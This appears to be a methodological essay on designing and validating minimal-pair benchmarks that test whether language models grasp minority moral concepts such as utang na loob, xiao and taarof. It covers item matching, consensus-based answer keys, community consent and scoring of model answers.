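The most careful recent example of this kind of construction, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), concerns ordinary English moral judgment. It studies a model completing sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", to find out whether the parts of the model that produce the answer respond to moral content, to norms of any kind or only to the word "morally".

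Their moral pairs consist of short phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". For comparison, they wrote pairs that differ on another norm, such as good manners, prudence, taste or sound reasoning. A third group describes things that are better or worse but involve no conduct to judge, such as a harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought.

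The researchers had seen in an earlier collection what problems poor matching can cause. Its edits averaged 4.2 tokens (words or pieces of words) in moral pairs but more than 7 in pairs about other norms, and the two versions were equally long in 64% of the moral pairs but only 15% of the others. The method copied internal activity from one version to the other, position by position, which goes wrong when the positions don't line up. One analysis seemed to show that models process moral pairs in two different ways, but the researchers found that in all 665 combinations of model and pair, the apparent difference depended entirely on whether the worse version had more tokens.

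Liga and colleagues therefore set strict rules for the new pairs. The two versions in each pair differ by one to three tokens and have the same number of tokens in all 14 models. Moral and other norm pairs use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions. No phrase contains a word that the researchers would count as an answer, and no two pairs share half of their content words. To choose which norm pairs people would rate, the researchers made 5,000 random selections and kept the one closest to the moral pairs in length, size of edit and position of edit. A tester who only reads a model's answers can use similar word counts instead of equal token counts, but the other rules still work well.

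Five people then rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each was meant for or what the study expected to find. They chose the better version and said whether the pair involved judging anyone's conduct. If it did, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference concerned morality, self-interest, manners, taste or evidence.

The researchers set the rule for keeping a pair before they collected any ratings. At least four of the five raters had to choose the intended better version, and at least four had to identify the intended kind of standard (moral, some other norm, or none). The median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the rest. This left 227 pairs: 80 of the 89 moral pairs, 107 of the 113 about other norms, and all 40 descriptive pairs.

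All 15 rejected pairs failed because too few raters saw the intended kind of standard, not because raters preferred the wrong version. Agreement was 0.977 on which version was better but only 0.738 on which standard was at stake, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People can thus agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the reason for it. For example, an insider may condemn Ana simply because they dislike selfishness, and the pair would then seem to test utang na loob without doing so.

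Fixing the rule in advance also prevents the tester from, perhaps unknowingly, dropping pairs that give unwelcome results. Liga and colleagues ran the models on all candidate pairs but did not look at the results until they had used the ratings to choose which pairs to keep.

### Balancing yes and no

In the surgery pair, the answer based on gratitude is yes for both the gift and the loan. A model that approves of everyone will also answer yes to both. If every separating pair had this form, we couldn't distinguish a tendency to answer yes from collapse.

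The remedy is to make the mainstream verdict yes in half of the separating pairs and no in the other half. For utang na loob, a pair with a mainstream verdict of no could use the resident from the previous section who receives desperately needed help and never acknowledges it. The helper is a neighbour acting from kindness in one case and an official doing their job in the other.

| | Utang na loob | Gratitude |
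|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses the daughter: gift / loan | no / yes | yes / yes |
| Resident never acknowledges the help: neighbour / official | no / yes | no / no |

A collapsed model answers yes twice about Ana and no twice about the resident, while a yes-saying model answers yes all four times. Balancing therefore lets the tester count the two errors separately.

Reversing the question takes less work but solves only part of the problem. If the tester asks "Has Ana done wrong?" instead of "Is Ana's conduct acceptable?", a model that tends to answer "yes" will now condemn her. But a model that tends to give favorable verdicts will excuse her under either wording. To detect that tendency, the tester needs cases in which applying the counterpart concept leads to disapproval.

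Reverse pairs also need balancing, because the minority concept gives the same verdict on both cases. A model that always approves gets the ladder pair right, and one that always disapproves gets the reverse pair about surgery right. If approval is correct for half of the reverse pairs and disapproval for the other half, neither model can get more than half of them right.

### Whether to name the concept

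A cue word such as the concept's own name can affect a model's answer regardless of what happens in the case. To measure this effect, Liga and colleagues showed the models every phrase in two forms, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". They put two example sentences before each form so that the models would complete the phrase with a judgment even without "morally".

Part of the study concerned *features*, which are recurring patterns that a separate program picks out from a model's internal activity. An earlier search had found features that were active for moral prompts but not for neutral ones. These features may have been responding to the wording rather than the moral content, because the moral prompts all ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically".

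The new pairs showed that most of these features responded mainly to the word "morally". Descriptive phrases ending in that word, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", have no moral content, but they activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. When the researchers removed "morally" from the moral phrases, activity fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level. Replacing "morally" with "socially" typically cut activity by about half. When the sentence began with "Morally speaking" instead, activity was hardly higher than with the word left out.

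The word "morally" affected the models' answers. The researchers measured how much more strongly a model approved of the better version of a pair than of the worse one, on a scale with a maximum of 2. For moral pairs, the median gap was 1.00 with the word and 0.71 without it. For descriptive pairs, it was 0.37 with the word and 0.64 without it. These results don't show that the models judge morality by one word, because the models still preferred the better version without it, and the features captured little of the difference between the two versions. The study also used fairly small models and short English phrases.

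The name "utang na loob" might work the same way. A model could associate the phrase with stories about ungrateful people and become more inclined to condemn anyone who refuses a favour. That inclination could easily raise its score on single cases, but the model can't get a separating pair right through that inclination alone, because the name appears in both cases and the right answers differ.

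If the prompt leaves out the concept's name and asks only whether Ana behaved well, a model that answers by the standard of ordinary gratitude hasn't made a mistake, because nothing in the prompt indicates another standard. So the prompt has to specify whose judgment matters, for example by asking how older people in Ana's home town in Batangas would see her conduct. The place name is also a cue, so it must be the same in both cases.

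Every pair is worth presenting both with and without the concept's name. A model that succeeds only with the name may have learned the concept but fail to apply it unprompted. If it succeeds only without the name, the name may be causing it to default to the dictionary translation, "debt of gratitude".

A model can also use the changed detail as a cue. If "gift" always means that utang na loob applies and "loan" always means that it doesn't, the model can get many pairs right by looking for those two words. The tester should vary the wording of the feature and include some interest-free loans that do create the debt. Liga and colleagues faced a similar problem and wrote extra pairs whose versions differ only in a word that is neither good nor bad in itself, such as "with" and "without" or "before" and "after".

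### Who should draft the pairs

Gardner and colleagues edited ten tests by hand, and for most of them each new item took one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Items for the grammar parser took about 15 minutes each. Separating pairs will probably be closer to the slow end, because the writer has to keep track of two concepts at once.

Liga and colleagues had a Claude model draft their candidate pairs, which then went through automatic checks and human rating. This was reasonable for everyday English morality, which current models handle well.

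The model drafting the pairs may confuse a minority concept with its mainstream counterpart. If a tester asks such a model for violations of utang na loob, it may describe people who forgot to say thank you or never returned a favour. These are also failures of gratitude, so the pairs don't separate the two concepts. Insiders might still approve them, because forgetting to thank someone who saved your father may well violate utang na loob. The tester therefore also has to check how the cases would be judged under gratitude.

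Missing pairs are harder to deal with than bad ones, because insiders can reject only the pairs they are shown. A model that treats a returned favour as settling everything is unlikely to invent Ana, who repaid the money and still owes something. The finished test may therefore be weakest where models misunderstand the concept. Gardner and colleagues warned more generally that a program usually has to be able to do the task before it can make edits that change the right answer.

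Using other models to check the drafts may not help. Liga and colleagues compared three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with five human raters on their original 242 pairs, then used the models instead of people for some later pairs. On the 228 pairs where at least four people agreed about the standard at stake, each model gave the same answer as the people on at least 224. But the three models together would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the human raters rejected. The models also agreed with one another more than the people did (0.95 compared with 0.74), though models that shared a misunderstanding of utang na loob would presumably agree just as closely.

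It is safer for insiders to supply the situations and for a model to help with matching, for instance by shortening a sentence or suggesting a neutral word. Someone should then reread the result, because a model editing Ana's story may also add that she felt guilty.

The tester should also avoid trying each draft on the model under test and keeping only the pairs it fails. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process because the items would otherwise reflect one model's quirks, though they thought it acceptable to try a few early drafts on a model to find out which kinds of edit were worth the effort. They also recommended labelling each edit by type from the start. On one test about the order of events, a model got 66.5% of the edited items right when the edit changed the order in which the events appeared, but 60.0% when it changed a linking word such as "before". For utang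 na loob, each label would name the distinguishing feature that the edit changes, so the tester could see whether a model ignores the helper's good will, the acute need or the fact that repayment doesn't end the debt.

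## Getting the right answers from people who use the concept

So far, the verdicts on Ana and Wei are the tester's guesses. To replace them with an answer key, the tester has to ask people who use the concepts to judge the cases, and then decide what counts as the right answer where they disagree.

### Whom to ask and what to ask them

The judges should have grown up with the concept, whatever their ancestry or nationality. Someone with Filipino grandparents who grew up speaking English in Chicago may know utang na loob mainly as "debt of gratitude". The group should include both people who usually give help and people who usually receive it, because a landlord and a tenant may have different ideas about what the tenant owes. Nobody should judge pairs they helped write. Like Liga and colleagues' raters, the judges shouldn't know what result each pair is meant to produce.

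It is safer to recruit broadly and estimate each judge's knowledge from their answers, by the method described below, than to go straight to recognised authorities such as elders or teachers. The evidence for relying on authorities is mixed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, cite studies in which Aguaruna women knew more than the men about varieties of manioc, and in which older women and curers in a Mexican town agreed more about illness than other women did. But Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, found that when people in the Ituri Forest of central Africa were asked about food taboos, those whose answers best matched their group's were not the better schooled, the more intelligent or the official keepers of tradition.

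Each judge answers three questions about each case.

1. By the standard of utang na loob, is Ana's conduct acceptable?
2. By the standard of gratitude, is it acceptable?
3. Do you yourself think she acted rightly?

The answers to the question about utang na loob supply the answer key. Asking judges separately for their own opinions helps keep those opinions out of the key. Otherwise, a young woman who thinks Ana has every right to live alone might call the refusal acceptable by utang na loob, when she means that she rejects what utang na loob demands.

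The question about gratitude shows whether a judge distinguishes the two concepts, but it is hard to translate because a Tagalog version of "gratitude" could easily end up meaning utang na loob. Bilingual judges can answer it in English. For everyone else, the tester can leave it out and rely on outsiders.

Judges should choose a verdict without seeing the tester's prediction. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark about how widely cultural norms apply, three annotators said whether they agreed with the label each norm already had. They were unanimous on 97.44% of the 3,323 norms that the benchmark kept. When people labelled norms from scratch, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the benchmark had already dropped norms with too little support, but some of the gap may come from people going along with the label they were shown.

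The judges also need a "can't tell" option. If several choose it, the case probably lacks a detail that insiders need, such as whether Ramon's daughter has anywhere else to stay. The two cases in a pair should appear far apart, because a judge who reads them side by side can see which detail is being tested.

### Why outsiders have to judge too

People who grew up with utang na loob can confirm that a detail changes the verdict under that concept. They are less reliable on whether the verdict under gratitude stays the same, because they may read gratitude through utang na loob. A second group, who know gratitude but not utang na loob, should therefore judge every case by gratitude. A draft pair works if the detail changes the first group's verdict under utang na loob but not the second group's verdict under gratitude.

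| | Outsiders give both cases the same verdict | Outsiders' verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Insiders' verdict changes** | Separating pair | The pair doesn't separate the concepts |
| **Insiders give both cases the same verdict** | The detail matters to neither concept | Reverse pair |

A tester is most likely to go wrong with a pair in the top right cell, because insiders will approve it without hesitation. The surgery pair would belong in that cell if outsiders excused Ana's refusal only when Ramon's money was a loan.

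Outsiders should be people who haven't picked up the minority concept from their neighbours. For a Māori concept, New Zealanders of European descent would be a doubtful choice. Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, point out that loanwords from te reo Māori, the Māori language, are part of the language spoken in the country. Some of the concepts may have come with the words.

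The tester can also ask a few outsiders to guess the insiders' verdicts, telling them only that utang na loob means "debt of gratitude." If they guess a pair correctly, the wording probably gives the answer away.

### Estimating the answers from agreement

An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses they regard as contagious doesn't know the right answers in advance, and doesn't know which villagers are well informed either. A tester with a set of pairs is in the same position. Romney and colleagues devised cultural consensus theory to estimate both things at once from the pattern of agreement. The theory rests on three assumptions:

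- every question has one right answer, which is the same for the whole group;
- informants answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same answers or guess alike;
- each informant is as likely to know the answer to one question as to another.

An informant's *competence*, D, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. On a yes-no question, an informant who doesn't know guesses, and is right half the time. So

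chance of a correct answer = D + (1 − D)/2

Nobody can observe this directly without an answer key, but the tester can observe how often two informants give the same answer. Their answers match whenever both know the correct one, which happens with probability D₁D₂. Otherwise at least one is guessing, and their answers match half the time.

match rate = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

Rearranging gives

D₁D₂ = 2 × match rate − 1

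Two informants give one equation with two unknowns, but adding a third gives three equations with three unknowns, which can be solved. Suppose Informants 1 and 2 match on 86% of the cases, 1 and 3 on 72.5%, and 2 and 3 on 70%. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Informant 1's competence, 0.81, so D₁ is 0.9. Then D₂ is 0.8 and D₃ is 0.5. With five informants there are ten such equations for five unknowns. Real answers never fit all ten exactly, so a computer finds the competences that fit best.

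Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' actual scores. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers, missing one because most students wrongly believed that an actor named Burton had starred in *Spartacus*. With only four students, two of them rather ill-informed, it recovered 37.

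The *Spartacus* question shows what happens when a mistake is popular. The same could happen with utang na loob if most recruits to a panel have come to understand it as ordinary gratitude. Their shared answers would look like knowledge, and the answer key would contain the confusion that the test is supposed to detect.

### How many votes settle a case

Once the tester has estimated competences, they weight each vote by how often that informant is right. An informant with D = 0.7 is right 85% of the time and wrong 15% of the time, so one vote multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Opposing votes from equally competent informants cancel out, so a 4 to 1 split among five such informants leaves three votes, and the odds are (0.85/0.15)³, or about 182 to 1.

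| Vote of five informants, each with D = 0.7 | Odds that the majority is right | Share of cases expected to split this way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | about 5,800 to 1 | 44% |
| 4 to 1 | about 182 to 1 | 39% |
| 3 to 2 | about 5.7 to 1 | 16% |

These figures assume that yes and no were equally likely beforehand and that the informants answered independently.

A 4 to 1 vote among informants is good enough for an answer key, but a 3 to 2 vote isn't, because the majority will be wrong in about 15% of such cases. A pair needs correct answers for both of its cases, and if both split 3 to 2, the chance that both majority verdicts are right is only about 72%. The tester should then find more informants or drop the pair.

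Romney and colleagues calculated how many informants a study needs. At an average competence of 0.7, nine are enough to settle at least 95% of questions with 99% confidence. At 0.5, the number rises to 23. Researchers testing minority concepts should probably plan for the larger number, since cases that separate two concepts are likely to be harder than everyday ones.

When informants differ in competence, a simple majority can mislead. Suppose Informant 1 from the earlier example (D = 0.9) says yes, and the other two (0.8 and 0.5) say no. The yes vote multiplies the odds for yes by 19, and the two no votes multiply the odds for no by 9 × 3 = 27. The odds for no are therefore 27 to 19, only slightly better than even.

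Two things can make the numbers look better than they are. First, the judges may not be independent, for example if they are relatives who discuss the cases over dinner or if they all learned the same textbook commentary on xiao. Second, they may guess in the same way. If two judges both answer "not acceptable" whenever they are unsure, they will match more often than the formula allows for and appear more competent than they are. Romney and colleagues note that measuring agreement by covariance instead of match rate avoids this second problem, and it would be sensible to calculate both.

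### Checking for a single shared concept

The theory assumes one answer key for the whole group. To check this, the tester makes a table with a row and a column for each informant and enters 2 × match rate − 1 for every pair. If a single key lies behind the answers, each entry is the product of the two informants' competences, apart from chance variation, so one list of competences can reproduce the table. The *first eigenvalue* measures how much of the table the best such list accounts for, and the second measures how much a further, unrelated list would add. The usual rule is that the first should be at least three times the second. No informant should have a negative competence, and the average competence should be reasonably high.

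People in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases in two ways. When 24 of them classified the diseases as contagious or not, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, and the average competence score was 0.82. When 23 of them said whether each disease needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative competence scores. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although many writers had described such beliefs as part of Latin American culture.

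Failing the check is therefore informative, but passing it proves less than it seems to. Aunger describes a study in which Americans assigned "hot" and "cold" values to foods as consistently as people from a culture with an explicit system for doing so. The Americans had no such system and seem to have relied on each food's spiciness and serving temperature. Insiders could likewise agree perfectly about Ana by drawing on some ordinary idea, which is another reason to ask outsiders.

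Simulated people can also pass this check. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had language models play four personas for each of 20 countries and answer 310 moral dilemmas per country. Every country's panel passed, and the first eigenvalue was typically more than 20 times the second. A tester who replaced insiders with personas would therefore get an excellent result without learning whether the answers were right.

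The check can also miss a real division. Suppose older and younger insiders form two equally large and equally competent groups, whose answer keys differ on a share *f* of the cases. Ignoring chance variation, the formulas above imply that the first eigenvalue is (1 − *f*)/*f* times the second. If the groups disagree on a tenth of the cases, the ratio is 9, and the panel passes easily. The panel would still pass if they disagreed on almost a quarter. By the same arithmetic, insiders and outsiders who agree on 95% of everyday cases would look like a single culture, with a ratio of 19. So the tester should run the check on the pairs alone and then compare the groups case by case.

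Aunger's own test of the theory is more damaging. He ran the analysis on different subsets of his interviews with 450 people in the Ituri Forest and got significantly different answer keys. Random samples from one ethnic group varied almost as much as samples from different groups. He concedes that he broke some unwritten rules of the method in how he built samples and recoded answers, so his results may exaggerate the problem. A tester can still easily copy his procedure by recalculating the key many times, leaving out some informants each time, and discarding any pair whose verdicts change.

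### When insiders disagree

A panel of ten might split 5 to 5 on Ana's refusal, and the tester can't tell why from the votes alone. The judges may have imagined different details, or the five older judges may have condemned her while the five younger ones excused her. The tester has to break the votes down by region, generation, gender and class, and ask a few judges on each side for their reasons.

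If the judges' reasons show that they disagree because they filled in a missing detail differently, the tester can add that detail to the story and ask again. If they still disagree and the split follows no pattern, it is best to drop the pair, because no answer to it can count as a mistake.

When answers split along a social line and each side agrees within itself, each group needs its own answer key. The Ilonggo and Tagalog versions of the debt may well need separate keys, and so may patrons and the people who depend on them. A panel made up only of patrons would record their side of the relationship as the culture's view. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on a version of consensus theory that allows for several answer keys. Each group must be large enough to support its own key, which means roughly nine people per group at a competence of 0.7.

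If there are two answer keys, the tester should score a model against each key as a whole. Accepting an answer that matches either key would be far too lenient, because every answer matches one of them on the items where they differ.

Other disputes are about what the concept itself requires. The long debate over *Analects* 13.18, the passage about the stolen sheep, includes one dispute of this kind and one that only resembles it. In the early 2000s the Chinese philosopher Liu Qingping argued that Confucian ethics encourages corruption by placing family ties above justice, and Guo Qiyong and others defended the tradition. But a critic like Liu can accept that xiao calls for the son's silence and object to xiao for that reason. He and a defender would then agree on what xiao requires and differ only in their own opinions of what the son should do. Their disagreement doesn't affect the answer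 key, provided that the tester asked about these two things separately.

Huang's reading raises a dispute about xiao itself. On his account, the son keeps quiet in public so that he can still persuade his father to right the wrong. In the test case, Wei says nothing to the neighbour, and the story doesn't mention whether he says anything to his father. A judge who shares Huang's view could reasonably answer that xiao doesn't justify his silence. Adding a sentence to both versions in which Wei privately urges the thief to return the sheep should restore agreement among most readers of the passage.

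A tester who wants to keep the dispute can still use the case without that sentence, but not as part of a scored pair. To show an understanding of xiao, a model should be able to explain that people who live by it disagree about whether silence is enough, and describe what each side thinks the son owes his father, instead of giving a flat yes or no.

Even native speakers of the same language can disagree sharply about what is culturally appropriate. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated the cultural appropriateness of models' responses from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 most disputed responses received at least one 1 and one 5. These are the extreme cases, but averaging a 1 and a 5 gives a 3, which neither rater chose.

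### Whether an answer key freezes a living concept

Many anthropologists would object to having an answer key at all. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises several well-known benchmarks for treating majority votes as the truth and disagreement as noise, when people continually renegotiate their culture and disagreement is a basic part of it. Aunger argues that every new belief starts with one person, so a description that keeps only what is widely shared leaves out the variation from which the next generation's customs will come. A model that learned to match the key might also stereotype people, for example by telling a Filipino nurse that she must support her benefactor's family for ever, when she and half her friends don't believe this.

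One reply to the charge of stereotyping is that the answer key describes a concept, not how a people behave or what they believe. "Utang na loob calls for Ana to take the daughter in" can be true even if most Filipinos in her position would say no and many think the demand unreasonable. This reply holds as long as nobody reports the results as what Filipinos think.

It doesn't answer the point about change, because what the concept requires can change too. The remedy is to treat the key as a dated record of what particular people said, and to ask again every few years. *ScopeBench* is a model for such a record. It publishes all three votes on every norm and flags the 85 norms (2.56%) on which the annotators split. For researchers who don't want to treat the majority as simply right, it also supplies labels based on the proportion of votes. Aunger himself recommends describing a group by the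 whole distribution of its members' beliefs, and published votes make that possible.

Refusing to write an answer key also has a drawback. A model has to give some verdict when a user asks about Ana, and if nobody has recorded what insiders think, it will probably apply the ordinary concept of gratitude. Refusing therefore also fixes a concept in place, but it is the mainstream concept rather than the insiders' own.

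The objection still has some force. A separating pair stays in the test only if insiders mostly agree on it, so the finished test shows the settled part of a concept and makes the community look more united than it is. Testers should report how many draft pairs they dropped because insiders disagreed. An answer key that is fair for testing may also be a poor target for training, because rewarding a model for matching it doesn't teach the model who dissents or why.

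### Consent and control

Testers don't have the right to publish some knowledge, and the people who hold it don't all agree about what may be shared. Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, surveyed 22 activists, teachers and leaders from Indigenous communities in the Americas. 77.3% said that their community had no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders, and one wrote that nobody has the right to restrict its spread. Others reported restrictions, and Mager and colleagues cite the controversy over a Hopi dictionary, in which people objected to sharing the language with outsiders at all. The researchers recruited respondents online and through people they knew, and they stress that the respondents spoke for themselves and not for their nations. The survey was about translation, so it is only a rough guide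 to what people would think of a test of moral concepts.

Most respondents could name nothing that would be harmful for a machine to translate, but those who could most often named religion, including ceremonies and healers' songs. Everyday conversation was the most favoured topic (15 people), followed closely by culture and traditions (14). Testers can usually respect these preferences by setting their pairs in kitchens and workplaces. If a concept's distinguishing features show only in ceremony, the community has to decide whether there should be a test.

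Respondents disagreed about who should own the data. The most common choice was the community (29.4%), followed by the speakers who took part (20.6%), while 17% chose the outside research group. Mager and colleagues therefore advise settling ownership before any work begins, with a separate agreement for commercial use. They add that it can be hard to know whom to ask, since some communities have no central authority. They also note that Creative Commons licences were not designed for Indigenous needs. Traditional Knowledge labels, which let a community state its own conditions for using its material, may suit those needs better.

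The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued in 2019, go further than individual consent. For a set of pairs, authority to control would mean that the community can refuse a pair, correct a verdict or withdraw the set, even if every judge signed a consent form. This suits a people with its own institutions, but nobody can consent on behalf of all the Iranians who practise taarof. For a concept like that, informed and properly paid judges are about as much as a tester can arrange.

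A community can withdraw its items only while they stay off the open web. Once they are posted there, companies may collect them as training text. The community then can't get them back, and a model may pass the test from memory. Sending a case to a company's model also gives that company the text, so restricted material should go only to models that the tester or the community runs on its own machines.

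Keeping everything secret can also create distrust, however. One respondent to Mager and colleagues was wary of academic institutions because the community couldn't access recordings that academics and libraries held. A reasonable arrangement is for the community to keep a full copy and decide who else may use it, while the tester publishes the method, the vote counts and a few sample pairs that the community has agreed to release.

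## Putting the pairs to a model and scoring the answers

After insiders confirm the verdicts, the tester must choose how to ask a model about each case, how often to ask, and how to score the answers. Getting any of these choices wrong can hide collapse or falsely suggest it.

### Four ways to ask

| Format | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no verdict, concept named | "By the standard of utang na loob, is Ana's conduct acceptable?" | Whether the model would apply the concept without the cue word |
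| Yes-no verdict, concept unnamed | "Would older people in Ana's home town find her conduct acceptable?" | Whether a wrong answer comes from collapse or from applying some other standard |
| Choice between two words | "Has Ana failed in utang na loob or in gratitude?" | Whether the model knows what the word requires or only where people use it |
| Free reply in role | "You are the employee. Answer your boss." | Whether the model would count a different reply as a mistake |

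The yes-no verdict with the concept named should supply the main score, because it is the question that insiders answered for the answer key.

A question that leaves out the concept's name has to name a community instead. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate 150 everyday scenarios for each of 90 societies, and then with no society named. For three of the models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. A question about Ana that named neither utang na loob nor her community would therefore mostly measure the model's default.

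Asking a model to choose between two words avoids yes-saying, but the question also needs "neither" and "both" as options. In the loan version of Ana's story, for example, she has failed in neither duty. A model might also choose "utang na loob" only because the characters are Filipino.

A free reply is closest to how people use these systems. *Cultural Compass* (2026) notes that tests of cultural norms mostly use true-false or multiple-choice questions, and argues for realistic, open-ended ones. But both concepts may allow the same reply, as with the taxi passenger who insists on paying. If the model plays Ana and invites the daughter to stay in both versions, the pair doesn't show whether the model distinguishes the two concepts.

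Role-play works better when the minority concept rules out the natural reply under the mainstream one. In the coffee scene, the employee should decline the boss's first offer and accept a later one. One version of the scene can stop at the first offer and the other at the later one. A model that applies only politeness will probably accept both times. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who refuses twice and accepts the third offer, so insiders have to decide how many refusals the coffee scene needs.

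A second model usually grades free replies. If the tester asks it whether a reply follows taarof, any tendency it has to confuse taarof with the mainstream near-synonym will affect the score. It is safer to ask the grader only whether the reply accepts, declines or does neither, and then compare its answer with the answer key.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had models state in their own words what they would do in a moral dilemma, and used a second model only to record the decision. Graders from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and disagreed only about whether a reply had committed to a decision at all. Taarof will be harder to grade, because "You're too kind, I couldn't trouble you" may be a refusal or a step towards accepting.

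### Yes, no and habits of answering

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" when asked yes-or-no questions in English, whereas people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question asserts. He gave five models passages from legal documents and asked about them in several ways, such as "Valid or void?" and "Is this clause valid?" In English, changing the first form to the second increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. For four of the five models, "no" also became more common when the question was whether the model *disagreed*, although "no" then means the opposite. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

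Newer models show a similar leaning. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and asked both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, a given judgment was about 22 percentage points more common when it required the answer "no" than when it required "yes".

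A tester can cancel much of this by asking about each case in both directions ("acceptable?" and "unacceptable?") and averaging. But comparing the two directions doesn't always reveal how strongly a model leans. Huang's study of yes-no bias found almost no leaning in GPT-5.6 Luna, run without reasoning, when it answered "yes" or "no". When it answered with the letters A and B instead, it leaned towards whichever letter affirmed the question, by 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The model may have a bias towards agreement that was offset in the first test by a bias against the word "yes".

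Huang and colleagues recommend two alternatives to scoring the opening word:

- attach letters to two complete statements, such as "By the standard of utang na loob, Ana's conduct is acceptable" and its opposite, and vary both the order of the statements and the wording of the question;
- ask for a full sentence and have a second model read what it asserts.

The two methods ranked the stories almost the same way, with a median correlation of 0.92. Native readers of four languages agreed with the second model's interpretation of 95.5% of 400 replies.

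Negative questions such as "Isn't Ana's conduct wrong?" are best avoided because a "yes" may mean that the conduct is wrong or that it isn't, depending on the language and the phrasing. A fixed rule for interpreting "yes" and "no" contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3% of replies to plain questions.

Exposing a model that approves of everyone's conduct still takes pairs with a mainstream verdict of no.

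### Separate sessions, repeated runs and several wordings

Each case in a pair should go to the model in a separate session. If both appear in one conversation, the model can pick out what changed and treat it as important, or repeat its first answer for consistency. Huang and Braun both sent every question as an independent request. A chat app that remembers earlier conversations is unsuitable for the same reason.

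The tester should record the model's version, the date and the reasoning setting. Huang found that models don't always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls. When models did reason at length, some answering habits weakened and others persisted.

Model outputs are usually partly random, so a single run can be misleading. Suppose a model gets the gift case right in 80% of runs and the loan case right in 60%. Because the sessions are separate, it gets both right in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of attempts. Running each case five times, for example, gives a rough estimate of these rates.

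The tester can also require every run to be right before giving credit, which makes credit for lucky guesses rarer. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing independently among five options would get all ten runs right about once in ten million attempts. For a yes-no pair with three runs of each case, the chance is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. But a competent model that is right 90% of the time on each case would get credit for only 0.9⁶ = 53% of pairs. Taking the majority answer for each case would give that model credit for more pairs, but a guesser would still get a quarter of them right. Neither rule helps against a fixed habit, which produces the same wrong answer every time.

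It also makes sense to use several wordings, each for both cases of a pair. Huang found that question form had little effect on dilemmas where a model strongly favored one answer and the most effect where it was nearly evenly split. A model that has partly learned a concept may be nearly split on many separating cases, so its score could depend heavily on the wording. The tester should report the average score and how much scores vary between wordings.

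### The language of the items

A case may lose the detail that decides it when it is translated. *PERCUL* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) contains 592 multiple-choice questions about short Persian stories that hint at something cultural without naming it. In one story, a mother greets her daughter after an exam, fetches a small container that gives off fragrant smoke, and circles her while silently praying. The reader has to recognise that she is burning *espand*, a seed that Iranians burn for protection. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 81.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for ordinary Persian speakers.

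The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the stories into English, which might have been expected to help models trained mostly on English text. Instead, the accuracy of the leading models fell by 6.6% to 14.5%. To find out why, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues examined the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered correctly only in Persian:

- In about 19%, the translation was correct but lost a cultural nuance, such as the respect that Iranians show to bread.
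- In about 27%, the translation was wrong because English had no equivalent. For example, separate words for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and crystal sugar all became "sugar bowl".
- In the remaining 54%, the translation was accurate and the model still got the answer wrong.

The last group suggests that Persian wording helps a model recall Persian customs, though some of these answers may have changed simply because the wording did. The models were from 2024, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

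Translation can also make a question too easy. A smaller number of questions were answered correctly only in English, where the translator had added explanations such as "a type of Persian drum". In a minimal pair, an added explanation could give away the answer, and if it appeared in only one case, the two cases would differ in a second way.

Ana's story has this problem. In Tagalog, the loan case would probably contain *utang*, which is the ordinary word for a debt and part of the concept's name, while the gift case might not. Using a loan in both cases, one with interest and one without, would fix this.

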